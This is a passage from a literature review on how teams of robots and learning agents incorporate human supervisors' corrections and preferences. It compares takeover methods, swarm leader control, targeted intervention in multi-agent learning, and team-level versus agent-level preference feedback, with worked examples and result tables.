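| Buzz Wire | −137.5 | −71.2 | −68.9 | −85.9 |
| Balance | 0.287 | 0.372 | 0.423 | 0.014 |
| Transport | 15.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 | 0.35 |

IBMARL beat pure imitation on every task and ended slightly above the demonstrator on Buzz Wire and Balance. On Transport, it remained far below the demonstrator, which delivered the package in only 28% of its episodes.

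One of the researchers also gave human demonstrations on Buzz Wire, but only 13 of the 24 episodes reached the goal. IBMARL still improved the score from −143.4 to −87.7, while the two comparison methods that used the demonstrations reached −109.4 and −132.9. The result comes from one person on one simulated task, but it fits the idea that a team should follow inconsistent demonstrations only where they seem to help.

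All of this depends on a known team reward. Zhang and colleagues say the demonstrations are meant to make the task learnable and are not needed to specify it. IBMARL can therefore help decide which robot should depart from its demonstrations, but it does not infer what the supervisor wants. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward learned from human preferences could replace the known one, but they have not tested this.

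The method has two other limits for a supervised team. The number of combinations doubles with each added robot, from 8 for three robots to 1,024 for ten. The imitation policies also stay frozen once trial and error begins, so the method cannot use the supervisor's later corrections.

### Switching between agents that predict their teammates

In R2BC, the person controls each agent in turn. In *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the operator switch between agents at any time and intervene only when it seemed necessary. Their agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The seekers were slower than the hiders, so chasing the nearest hider usually failed, and the seekers had to surround or ambush their targets. The operator directed one seeker at a time by clicking where it should go, while the others went on chasing.

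The researchers first trained policies on thousands of episodes without human input, then adjusted them using 40 minutes of guidance. In the most successful version, a network learned to predict what every seeker would do next, including the one acting. They then froze that part of the network and trained only the layers that turn its internal description of the scene into a move.

| Seekers' policy | 2 seekers, 1 hider | 3 seekers, 3 hiders | 4 seekers, 4 hiders |
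|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest hider | 31.6% | 36.4% | 48.7% |
| Imitation that looks several steps ahead, no human guidance | 71.8% | 66.4% | 81.3% |
| The same, with human guidance | 64.7% | 66.0% | 80.7% |
| Prediction of the whole team, with human guidance | 78.7% | 86.0% | 94.2% |

Human guidance did not help the seekers that had not learned to predict their teammates. One likely reason is that a takeover sending a seeker round the other side makes sense only in relation to what the other seekers are doing, so the detour seems arbitrary to an agent that cannot represent this. The table has no row for team prediction without guidance, so it does not show how much prediction and guidance each contributed. But in two smaller tests, Ji and colleagues found that success rose with each increase in guidance from 10 to 40 minutes, so the guidance itself probably helped.

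All the guided seekers appear to share a single network, with an extra layer in the input image to mark which one is acting. The operator can therefore change all the seekers by teaching one. Ji and colleagues also built mixed teams, in which some seekers used the guided policy and the rest used the unguided version that looks ahead. With two seekers and one hider, the mixed team succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% when both seekers used the guided policy. The best mixed team also outperformed the fully guided team in three of the other five settings and roughly matched it in the remaining two.

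In this comparison, the operator's corrections served a goal that all the seekers shared, but the team often did better when only some of them changed, because at least one seeker still had to chase the hider into the ambush. The two policies differed both in guidance and in their ability to predict teammates, so the result does not isolate the effect of the corrections.

On real robots, mixed teams of three seekers caught all the hiders in 16 or 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 to 13 for seekers that chased the nearest hider. With two seekers, the difference was one trial.

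### Teaching a group through its controller

An older approach lets the trainer decide how much of the team a correction applies to. *Learning from Demonstration with Swarm Hierarchies* (Sullivan and Luke, 2012) extends a system called HiTAB (Hierarchical Training of Agent Behaviors) from one robot to groups. The trainer first breaks a task into simple behaviours, such as wandering or approaching a colour, and then teaches the robot when to switch between them. Each time the trainer selects a new behaviour, the program records the old behaviour, the new one and the robot's sensor readings. From these examples, it learns a rule for switching in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. If the robot later does the wrong thing, the trainer's correction adds examples and the program relearns the rule.

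To train a group, the trainer puts about five robots under a controller, a program that selects the behaviour they all perform. Controllers can themselves be grouped under higher controllers. The trainer teaches one level at a time, from the bottom up. All agents at the same level share the same learned rules, though each agent may be at a different stage in carrying them out.

An experiment with four real robots showed why the extra level was useful. Their task was to spread out, attack an intruder and return to base. When each robot ran its own copy of the behaviour, a robot that found the intruder attacked alone. If one robot captured the intruder, the others could go on searching indefinitely. Each robot was following its training correctly given the information it had. Sullivan and Luke solved the problem by training a controller to send all the robots to attack when any of them saw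 the intruder, and back to base when any had captured it.

They then compared the two arrangements in simulation, where robots had to work together to pull boxes too heavy for one robot. Over 100 runs, 50 robots in ten groups of five collected significantly more boxes than 50 independent robots, which often got stuck waiting at a box for help. When some boxes needed 25 robots, a second level of controllers improved the result again. The largest test had 625 robots and 156 controllers. These experiments measured the benefit of controllers but did not test whether trainers can tell which level needs a correction.

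### Fleets in which every robot changes

In interactive fleet learning, takeovers of single robots train one policy for all the robots, which avoids the choice. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) distinguishes such a fleet from a swarm. Robots in a fleet work in separate places, such as different bins on an assembly line, while robots in a swarm coordinate in the same place.

Research on robot fleets concentrates on which robots supervisors should help. In *Fleet-DAgger*, a program ranks the robots by priority and assigns free supervisors to those at the top. The best ranking took into account whether a robot had failed and needed a reset, was uncertain what to do, or was at risk of failing. In simulations with 100 robots and ten programs acting as supervisors, this ranking earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of supervision as other rankings. With four real robot arms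 and two human supervisors, the advantage was small. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a robot trained on their choices looks uncertain even when it needs no help.

Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, instead tried to learn which robot the supervisor would choose to take over. People supervised four simulated robots and chose freely which to control. The model gives each robot a score φ for how useful a takeover would be, and assumes

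P(choose robot i) = e^φ_i / (e^φ_1 + … + e^φ_n)

If two robots score 3 and 2, the person picks the first about 73% of the time, though the second may need help almost as badly. A simpler model treated every robot the person left alone as one that needed no help. In tests with a simulated supervisor and 12 robots, the simpler model picked the supervisor's preferred robot 32% of the time, compared with 79% for the model of relative choice. The gap illustrates the danger of treating a lack of intervention as approval when a supervisor can attend to only one agent.

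Twelve people then supervised 12 robots each. The robots earned significantly more reward when the learned model chose which robot the person should control than when the person chose.

Swamy and colleagues assume that each robot's score is independent of the other robots, which keeps the model manageable for large fleets. This assumption suits robots in separate places, but not two arms holding one bag, because the value of taking over the left arm depends on what the right arm is about to do.

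### Separate and shared policies

These designs differ mainly in how much of the policy the agents share. A takeover of one agent can directly change another's behaviour if the two share a policy, but not if their policies are separate. Neither arrangement is better for every task.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) proves when a team gains from letting its members divide their effort differently. Suppose two robots, each with one unit of effort, must cover two goals. A goal's score is the largest effort any one robot puts into it, and the team's score is the lower of the two goals' scores. If both robots must divide their effort in the same way, their best score is 0.5, which they get by putting half into each goal. If each takes a different goal, the score is 1. When the reward instead requires all the robots to go to the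 same goal, they gain nothing by differing.

The result concerns behaviour, and robots with the same policy can still behave differently if they observe different things. In simulations by Amir and colleagues, separate networks lost their advantage as the robots became better able to sense one another. Differences in what robots observe can also limit where a correction applies. For example, a supervisor might take over a delivery robot to slow it down because it is carrying glass. If the shared policy receives each robot's load as an input, it can learn to slow robots down only when they carry glass. Without that input, the whole fleet may slow down.

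Observation was not always enough. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a fully shared policy fell behind when simulated agents had to push a package together, spread out over several targets or play football. They describe an earlier compromise that gives each agent

policy of agent i = shared policy + λ × deviation of agent i

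where λ controls how much the agents may differ. This has the same form as the earlier split of a goal into a shared part and an individual part. It also leaves the same question after a takeover, namely which of the two parts to change.

Büchi and colleagues argue that deviations should belong to behaviours, because agents change roles. In one of their tasks, an agent must stand on a plate to hold a door open until its teammates are through, then move on once another agent holds a second plate. If a supervisor corrected the agent on the plate for leaving too early, the correction should apply to whichever agent stands there next. Their method handled the change of roles, unlike the four comparison methods, but it learned from a known reward rather than from a supervisor.

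The best amount of sharing may also change as a team learns. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), two language-model agents, one that searched and one that wrote answers, did slightly better with a shared policy early in training. Separate policies did better later, as the roles became more specialised. A team with few corrections may similarly benefit from pooling them at first, then relying more on each agent's own record as that record grows.

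### When each answer to scope fails

| Design | Who learns from a takeover of agent A | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| R2BC | A only | The lesson applies to everyone, and the supervisor has to repeat it for each agent |
| IBMARL | A first, then the team through a known reward | The reward leaves out the reason for the takeover |
| Hide-and-seek with team prediction | All agents that use the guided policy | Some agents need to go on as before |
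| HiTAB | Every agent at the level the trainer is teaching | The trainer corrects the wrong level, or one agent needs an exception |
| Interactive fleet learning | Every robot | Robots have different roles, and their observations do not show it |

In each case, the designer decides before the first takeover which agents will learn. HiTAB gives the trainer some choice by letting them pick the level at which to teach, but none of the methods uses the takeover itself to estimate how widely the correction should apply.

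R2BC also has a problem when two agents must change together. In the earlier example of two arms carrying a grocery bag, a torn bag is worse than a wet one. While the supervisor controls the left arm, the right arm follows its old policy and moves towards the water, so the supervisor gets the best immediate result by moving the left arm the same way. The left arm then learns to carry the bag into the water, and the right arm learns the same when the supervisor switches to it. To teach the correct path, the supervisor has to act as if the other arm already knew it, and accept a torn bag during the lesson.

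IBMARL would avoid this only if it happened to find the joint change by trial and error and the known reward favoured that change. The reward can also undo what the supervisor taught. Suppose the supervisor steers a delivery robot around a flower bed, but the reward depends only on delivery time. The critics will rate the straight route more highly, the influence of imitation will fade, and the robot will go back to driving over the flowers.

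## Swarm research: influence that spreads from one member

The takeover methods in the previous section retrain robots' policies, but a supervisor can redirect a whole robot swarm without retraining. Swarm robots follow simple local rules, such as moving in the same direction as nearby robots, so a change in one robot spreads to the others. Walker (2017) reviews ways to control swarms in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* and notes that a supervisor usually cannot address each robot separately. In leader-based control, the supervisor instead steers one or a few robots, called leaders, and relies on the rest to respond.

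### How one robot's turn spreads

Suppose four robots, A to D, drive side by side in a row, and each senses only the robots next to it. At every update, each robot averages its own heading with its neighbours':

new heading = (own heading + neighbours' headings) / (1 + number of neighbours)

All four start at 0°. The supervisor then turns A to 90° and holds it there.

| Updates | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
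| 0 | 90° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 90° | 30° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 90° | 40° | 10° | 0° |
| 3 | 90° | 47° | 17° | 5° |
| 10 | 90° | 67° | 49° | 42° |
| 29 | 90° | 85° | 82° | 80° |

The effect reaches D after three updates, but D needs 29 to come within 10° of A. If the supervisor holds B instead, which has two neighbours, D needs only 14. If the supervisor turns A once and lets go instead of holding it, A starts averaging too, which pulls it back towards the others, and all four robots settle at 18°. Turning B once would leave them at 27°.

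Copying is much faster than averaging. If each robot adopts the heading of the leader, or of a neighbour that has already adopted it, D reaches 90° after three updates. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014) compared the two rules. People who steered a simulated swarm between goal points did significantly better when the robots copied the leader, but averaging kept the swarm better connected. Averaging also worked slightly better under noise in simulations without people, but when people were in control, sensing errors harmed both rules equally. However, *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) found that errors harmed copying more, so the advantage of averaging under noise may depend on the set-up.

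Under either rule, the swarm turns without any robot estimating why the supervisor turned A. If the supervisor turned A because there were people ahead, the others turn away from the people too, but they learn nothing about people and will drive toward the next group they meet. If the supervisor was sending A home with a damaged wheel, the others follow it home. Whatever the supervisor's reason, the correction applies to every robot its effect can reach.

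### Which members to steer, and how strongly

A supervisor may need several leaders to control a larger swarm. Walker, Amraii and colleagues measured how far robots can be from a leader before control suffers. In a "1-hop" swarm, every robot is a leader or has one as a neighbour. In a "2-hop" swarm, the nearest leader to some robots is a neighbour's neighbour, and each further hop adds another link. People reached far fewer goals with a 2-hop swarm than with a 1-hop swarm, but the differences between 2, 3 and 4 hops were not statistically significant. So once some robots get the supervisor's influence second-hand, reducing the number of leaders further may make little difference. With sensing errors, however, people had more trouble the fewer leaders there were. The same group's *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (2014) found that people steered just as well with only limited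 information about the swarm.

A leader in this sense ignores its neighbours and does what the supervisor tells it. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) compared leaders with "stakeholders", which respond to both the supervisor and their neighbours. In some kinds of swarm, groups of stakeholders kept their influence better than groups of leaders did.

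In *Balancing Human and Inter-Agent Influences for Shared Control of Bio-Inspired Collectives*, Brown, Jung and Goodrich (2014) tried to make a flock of 100 simulated agents switch from travelling in one direction to circling in a ring. They varied the number of stakeholders and the weight each gave to the supervisor, from 0 (none) to 1 (full priority over the stakeholder's neighbours).

| Agents the supervisor influences | Weight on the supervisor | Result |
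|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | The flock did not change |
| 20 | 1 | The group became poorly connected |
| 40 | 0.7 | The group formed a ring |
| 90 | 1 | The ring was unstable until the supervisor let go |

So influencing 40 agents fairly strongly worked better than influencing 90 as strongly as possible. The group stayed together only if the stakeholders kept responding to their neighbours. The supervisor also had to keep signalling until the slowest agents had responded, which is why a single turn by robot A achieves so little.

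Strong influence also does more harm when the supervisor is wrong. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm that searches for the best of several sites the way honeybees choose a nest. A supervisor could place a beacon to attract robots to a site. A weak beacon attracted only exploring robots that came near it. A strong one also drew robots out of their base and made them ignore other sites. In one test, a simulated supervisor kept directing robots to a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with the strong beacon, compared with at most 21% with the weak one. A beacon affects many robots directly, but a mistaken correction to one robot could spread as widely if all the others copied it.

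### When to give the next command

When a supervisor manages several independent robots, each one tends to do worse the longer the supervisor ignores it, but a swarm can do better if the supervisor leaves it alone for a while. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command.

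An invented example with one robot shows how waiting can save time. Every second, the robot covers half the remaining distance to its goal. It starts at 0 metres and is heading for 16 metres when the supervisor decides it should go to 8 metres instead.

| When the new command arrives | Position at that moment | Total time to get within 0.5 m of the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 m | 4 seconds |
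| After 1 second | 8 m | 1 second |
| After 2 seconds | 12 m | 5 seconds |

The robot moves faster towards a distant goal, so the old command takes it to 8 metres sooner than the new one would. In a swarm, each robot may pass its new position at a different moment, which makes the best time for the whole group hard to identify.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues looked for the effect in an experiment with 21 people (*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, 2012). Each person guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. The person broadcast a heading to every robot, and each robot received it with a random error. The robots corrected these errors by averaging their headings with their neighbours'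 every two seconds, but a new command brought the errors back.

Each person did the task three times, once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction between person and swarm, and once with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
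| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what each command had done. They gave fewer commands, and the swarm stayed significantly better connected. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But people with a delay and no prediction also found significantly fewer targets than people without a delay, so although the experiment shows that waiting helped the swarm stay connected, it doesn't show that waiting helped it find targets. The delay also left people with out-of-date information, which may have hidden a benefit of waiting.

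In a more direct test, people watched a swarm moving into one formation and chose when to send it to another. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to come close to the best moment, and that a display of the quantities the robots were converging on could help. People still made errors, almost always by giving the command too early, according to Li, Nam and colleagues in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*.

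Neglect benevolence also affects what a team can infer from its supervisor. A supervisor who has learned to wait will stay silent after a correction while the other agents adjust. If the team reads this silence as approval, it may stop adjusting too soon. An impatient supervisor may cause the opposite problem by correcting agent B for something it was about to fix in response to agent A. B would then have two reasons to change and might overshoot.

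### An extra decision before one agent's choice

Swarm robots respond to a leader because a designer gave them a rule to follow. Agents that learn by trial and error can instead discover how to respond to a teammate whose behaviour has changed. Liu and colleagues rely on this in their targeted intervention method, which guides one agent while the whole team learns.

The analysis of the method uses multi-agent influence diagrams, which Koller and Milch introduced in 2001. A diagram has three kinds of node: decisions that agents make, chance events, and utilities, which are the agents' rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and an arrow into a utility shows what the reward depends on.

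In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice wants to build a patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks the view of the sea. She can secretly poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and can hire a tree doctor. When Alice decides whether to build, she knows whether Bob has hired one, but she cannot see the tree's health directly. So to judge whether the patio is worth building, she has to consider whether she poisoned the tree and what would lead Bob to call the doctor.

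A relevance graph shows only the decisions and these dependencies between them. It has an arrow from Bob's decision to Alice's if Alice needs to know Bob's rule for deciding in order to choose her own. If the arrows never form a loop, the agents' rules can be worked out one at a time, starting with those that others depend on. If the arrows form a loop, each agent needs to know another's rule first, and agents that learn separately may keep adjusting to each other without settling on compatible rules. A common remedy is to train them together.

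Liu and colleagues address this by adding a "pre-decision" node just before one agent's choice. The node takes in the agent's observations and a signal for an additional goal, and its output guides the choice. In their analysis, this guidance breaks the loop because the teammates can treat the guided agent's behaviour as given and adapt to it. The guided agent maximises the team's reward plus a reward for the additional goal, while its teammates maximise only the team's reward.

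The highway merge shows how guidance can steer a team to one of two equally good equilibria. Suppose cars A and B reach the merge at the same time. The team scores 10 if one goes and the other yields, and 0 if both go or both yield. Either order of merging is an equilibrium, and both earn the team the same reward. The designer wants B to go first, so they give A a bonus of 1 for yielding. Early in training, when B goes about half the time, A's expected reward is 5 for going and 6 for yielding. A therefore starts to yield more often, B learns to go, and the team settles on the order the designer wanted.

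The same bonus would fail if the cars had already settled on the other order. When B yields, A earns 10 by going and 1 by yielding. To make yielding A's best choice whatever B did, the bonus would have to exceed 10. Guidance that can steer a team while it is forming habits may therefore be too weak to change them later, when most corrections arrive.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, some intervention on an agent maximizes the probability of the desired outcome, and that this probability is no lower than before. The guarantee is weak because the best intervention could be to do nothing. Even if another intervention would help, the proof does not show that training will find it.

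### Results in two simulated games

Liu and colleagues tested the method in two games, with five training runs for each result. The first game comes from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple tasks. Three agents must spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. The guided agent received extra reward for approaching one particular landmark.

The second was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team must play each colour's cards in order from 1 to 5 and can give only a limited number of hints. Good teams rely on conventions. Under one called "5 Save", a player who sees that a teammate has a 5 and has had no hint about it should hint at that card first, because each colour has only one 5 and the teammate might discard it. The guided player lost a point of extra reward for giving a different hint in that situation.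 Another convention, "The Chop", makes discards predictable by requiring players to discard the newest card they have had no hint about.

| Comparison | Main task | Additional goal |
|---|---|---|
| The same learning methods without guidance | Guided teams generally did better | Guided agents did much better |
| Extra reward for one agent, but no pre-decision | Guided teams did better | Similar |
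| Guidance for every agent | Similar with two Hanabi players, better for one guided agent with four | One guided agent did better than the average of several |
| Two methods that reward every agent for useful behaviour in the main task | Guided teams did better | Not part of these methods |

When one agent received guidance, teams whose members learned separately did about as well as teams trained together, as predicted from the relevance graphs. The second row shows that a reward alone was enough to teach one agent the additional goal, but the agent then did less for the main task.

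Guided teams clearly outperformed unguided teams in which each agent had its own network, but often only matched unguided teams that shared one. Liu and colleagues also added noise to what Hanabi players could infer about their cards. Guided teams lost their advantage in both the score and the convention when the noise was added only after training, but kept it when the noise was present throughout. This suggests that the teammates had adapted specifically to the conditions they trained in.

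Another experiment tested which agent to guide, using a version of the landmark task in which one agent moved five times as fast as the other two. Guiding one of the slower agents improved the team's final score modestly more than guiding the fast one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hard part was coordination between the two slow agents, so making one of them more predictable helped most. By the same reasoning, the best agent for a supervisor to correct may be one that its teammates have trouble predicting, even if another agent is more capable or made the larger mistake.

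In all these experiments, the designers chose the guided agent by hand and wrote the additional goal as a reward function, so no agent had to infer it. If a human player stopped an agent from discarding a card, the reason might be "The Chop", or the player might know that this card was valuable. Targeted intervention starts after someone has determined the reason. The teammates also trained for a long time, two million time steps in the landmark task. A supervisor who corrects one robot at home cannot count on the others having that much time to adapt.

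### Copying a correction or adapting to it

Guiding one car is enough at the merge because the second car only has to notice that the first now yields. The second car doesn't need to know that the designer wanted it to go first. If it copied the first car, both would stop and the team would score 0. Copying works well for tasks in which all the agents should do the same thing, such as travelling together, but adapting is better when their actions should complement each other.

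Adapting can also go wrong. Suppose several robots are searching a frozen field, and the supervisor turns one away from thin ice. A teammate trained to cover any area that others leave unsearched will drive onto the ice. A robot that copied the turn would stay safe. But if the supervisor had turned the first robot away because its battery was low, copying the turn would leave part of the field unsearched, and the teammate would be right to search it.

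The teammates see the same turn in both cases, so no fixed rule for responding to it can be right in both. They need evidence about the reason for the turn, such as the first robot's battery level or a message from the supervisor.

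## Training experiments: judging the team or judging each agent

A team that cannot infer the reason for a correction from one example may be able to learn it from many. In the experiments below, researchers record a simulated team at work and collect team-level or agent-level feedback on the recordings. They usually use this feedback to train a reward model, a program that estimates the supervisor's reward function, and the agents then learn by trial and error to score well on it. In most of the experiments, a program supplies the feedback because people could not provide enough.

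### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of recordings, because people find it easier to say which of two is better than to give each a score. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that the supervisor prefers recording 1 to recording 2:

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two recordings under the supervisor's reward function. If the totals are 5 and 3, the supervisor prefers the first recording 88% of the time. If they are equal, the supervisor prefers each recording half the time. The learner has no access to the totals, so it starts with an initial reward model and adjusts it to make the supervisor's actual choices as probable as possible.

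With a team, each recording contains what every agent observed and did, and R is the team's total. The formula stays the same, but each choice reveals less about any one agent. If the first recording is better by 2 points, agent A may have contributed 2 points more than in the second and agent B the same, or A may have contributed 5 more and B 3 less. The supervisor's choice is equally probable in both cases.

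Other recordings can resolve this question. If A behaves identically in both recordings of a pair and only B behaves differently, the choice between them is evidence about B. The data-coverage theorems require recordings of single-agent departures for a similar reason.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combine this kind of evidence with an assumption about how the agents' contributions add up. Their method skips the reward model and learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward of an action. It builds the team's value from a local value for each agent:

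team value = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Each q depends only on what that agent observes and does, and the program learns the weights w. The reward for a step is the value of acting now minus the discounted value of the situation that follows, so the program can put the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust all the local values at once to fit the team-level choices. After training, each agent can act on its own local value. O-MAPL outperformed earlier methods in simulated battles and robot-control tasks, with labels from hand-written rules and from a language model.

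Bui and colleagues chose a simple sum because more complicated combinations tended to fit limited data too closely. But a sum cannot represent every preference. Take the two arms that carry a grocery bag, and suppose the supervisor's ranking is:

1. Both arms go left, and the bag stays dry and whole.
2. Both go right, and the bag gets wet.
3. The arms go different ways, and the bag tears.

For the second outcome to rank above the third, each arm's contribution must be higher when it goes right than when it goes left, whichever way the other arm goes. The sum then wrongly ranks "both right" above "both left". No amount of data can fix this, because what one arm should do depends on what the other does.

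MAPT, a method from 2024, models such dependence directly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe it in a paper on training a swarm of unmanned boats from human preferences. They say it uses a cascade of Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to capture how behaviour depends on earlier moments and on teammates. A third method, DPM, combines team-level judgements with comparisons of which agents contributed more within a recording, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*.

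Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained teams of language models on team-level preferences, for writing, coding, tool use and travel planning, in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*. They judge the whole team's solution because the agents share one objective and because many tasks don't divide into meaningful parts to judge separately. Their annotator knows the true reward and picks the solution with the higher reward.

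Their teams performed nearly as well as teams trained directly on a well-defined reward, but they did poorly in most tasks when each agent saw only its own part of the context during training and was compared with solutions from agents that shared everything they knew. A supervisor who watches all the agents at once could cause the same problem by preferring teamwork that the agents cannot produce from what each of them can see.

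### Marking individual boats

Kim and colleagues tested whether judging each agent separately makes the supervisor's wishes easier to learn. Five simulated boats defended an island against five faster intruders. The boats had already learned the task and succeeded in 85.3% of episodes, but their reward left out three things that an operator might want:

- **Boundary:** the boats should stay inside a circle.
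- **Crossing:** they should not cross one another's paths in a risky way.
- **Allocation:** each boat should deal with a different intruder.

No people gave feedback. Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write a script that read the log of each episode and marked every boat as good or poor on one criterion. They then applied the Bradley-Terry formula to boats instead of recordings. If boat i has a good mark and boat j a poor one in the same episode, the reward model learns to make

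P(i better than j) = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ)

as high as possible, where r is its score for each boat. An episode with two poor boats and three good ones supplies six such comparisons. One model scores all the boats and takes their teammates' movements into account, so what it learns from one boat applies to any boat in the same situation.

The table shows how often the reward models predicted preferences correctly after training on labels from 10,000 episodes.

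| Criterion | Team-level labels | Agent-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Crossing | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| Allocation | 84.0% | 94.7% |

A model can easily work out which boats spoiled a team's record by being outside the circle, because that depends on each boat alone. A risky crossing involves two boats, so if the label only shows that something went wrong among five boats, any of ten pairs could have caused it.

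The comparison favours agent-level labels because they supply five marks for every episode, which gave the model that learned from them more information. Kim and colleagues also do not explain how they made the team-level labels. Their results show that detailed labels help when the fault lies between agents, but not that providing them is the best use of a supervisor's time.

Kim and colleagues next retrained the boats, using the original reward plus λ times the learned reward. The retraining took a tenth as long as the original training.

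| Criterion | Island defended, before → after | Criterion satisfied, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 85.3% → 84.7% | 67.7% → 72.4% |
| Crossing | 85.3% → 89.5% | 38.6% → 45.0% |
| Allocation | 85.3% → 88.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% |

Retraining made the boats comply modestly more often without noticeably weakening their defence of the island, but they still satisfied the crossing criterion less than half the time. The reward model could tell good boats from poor ones almost perfectly, so recognising what the supervisor wants is evidently much easier than getting five boats to do it. The script that produced the labels also measured compliance, so the result does not show that a human operator would have been more satisfied. Because Kim and colleagues left team-level labels out of this stage, nobody knows how much worse the boats would have behaved with them.

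When λ was 5 or less, the boats defended the island about as well as before, but at 25 or more they stopped defending it. The boundary rule conflicted slightly with the task, since boats that stayed inside the circle tended to earn less of the original reward. The other two rules were consistent with the task.

Wrong labels did less damage, with accuracy falling to 99.0%, 95.0% and 91.0% when Kim and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels at random. A supervisor's habit of blaming the nearest boat would not produce random errors like these.

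Two features of the method would cause difficulties with a real supervisor. The first is that it counts every boat without a poor mark as good. This is safe when a script checks all five boats. But suppose a person watches only two boats and marks one of them as poor. The method generates four comparisons, each ranking the poor boat below another boat, and three of them involve boats the person never looked at. If one of those boats did exactly what the poor boat did, the model learns that the same behaviour is both good and bad.

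The other difficulty is that the model learns nothing from an episode in which the whole team is at fault. If all five boats leave the circle, they all get poor marks, and there is no good boat to compare them with. To correct the entire team, a supervisor would have to compare the episode with a different one.

### Keeping the reasons for feedback apart

A poor mark also doesn't show why it was given. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate reward model for each criterion, so it was always clear which criterion a mark concerned. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, tested what happens when the same signal is used for two kinds of reason.

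Two agents took turns at a game of Tetris with coloured blocks. Their joint aim was to clear rows, but each also liked some colours to be next to each other and disliked other combinations. One of two social codes determined how far an agent had to respect these tastes. Under the stricter code, any move that harmed the other agent was unacceptable. A simulated trainer judged whether each move was effective and whether it was acceptable. Because the agents took turns, it was always clear whose move the feedback concerned.

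When the agents received the two judgements separately, they learned to follow the code, and in the last three of ten games they cleared nearly as many rows as the code allowed. When agents received both judgements on one channel, a move that cleared a row by breaking the code drew both praise and criticism. These agents cleared many rows but broke the code about as often as agents that received no social feedback.

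The experiment was small and the trainer was a program, but the lesson probably carries over to a supervised team. A supervisor may stop a robot because its plan is inefficient or because it is in somebody's way. Being in somebody's way is more likely to be a reason that applies to every robot. An interface with a separate button for each reason would add little work.

### A separate teacher for each agent

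A supervisor can compare boats with one another because they do the same job, but could hardly say whether a firefighting aircraft had done better than a ground crew. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* proposes a method, MAGPIE, that compares each agent only with itself. Every agent has its own teacher and reward model. The teacher watches two recordings of the team and picks the one in which its agent did its job better, considering the agent's role and its effect on teammates. MAGPIE then trains the team to maximise the sum of the agents' learned rewards.

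The method's guarantees depend on how good the teachers are. Its central assumption is that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's policy exactly when the change would raise the whole team's return, with the other agents' behavior unchanged. Judging this means answering the question behind counterfactual credit, so the teacher must know the team's goal and have already worked out how the agent affects it. The method therefore passes on the teacher's solution to the credit problem rather than solving it independently.

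The proof for summed rewards also assumes that an agent's improvement never costs its teammates more than the agent gains. To encourage this, the training of each reward model includes a penalty, or regulariser:

penalty = λ × max(0, team total for the rejected recording − team total for the preferred one)

Suppose A's teacher prefers the first of two recordings, and the reward models currently give these scores:

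| | Preferred for A | Rejected for A |
|---|---|---|
| A's reward | 5 | 2 |
| B's reward | 1 | 6 |
| Team total | 6 | 8 |

The models' scores match the teacher's judgement of A but imply that the team as a whole did worse in the preferred recording. With λ at 0.02, as in the experiments, the penalty is 0.04, which pushes the models slightly towards scores that remove the conflict. Leaving the penalty out made little difference to performance, though training became slightly less stable towards the end. The paper attributes the small difference in performance to the teachers having already taken teamwork into account.

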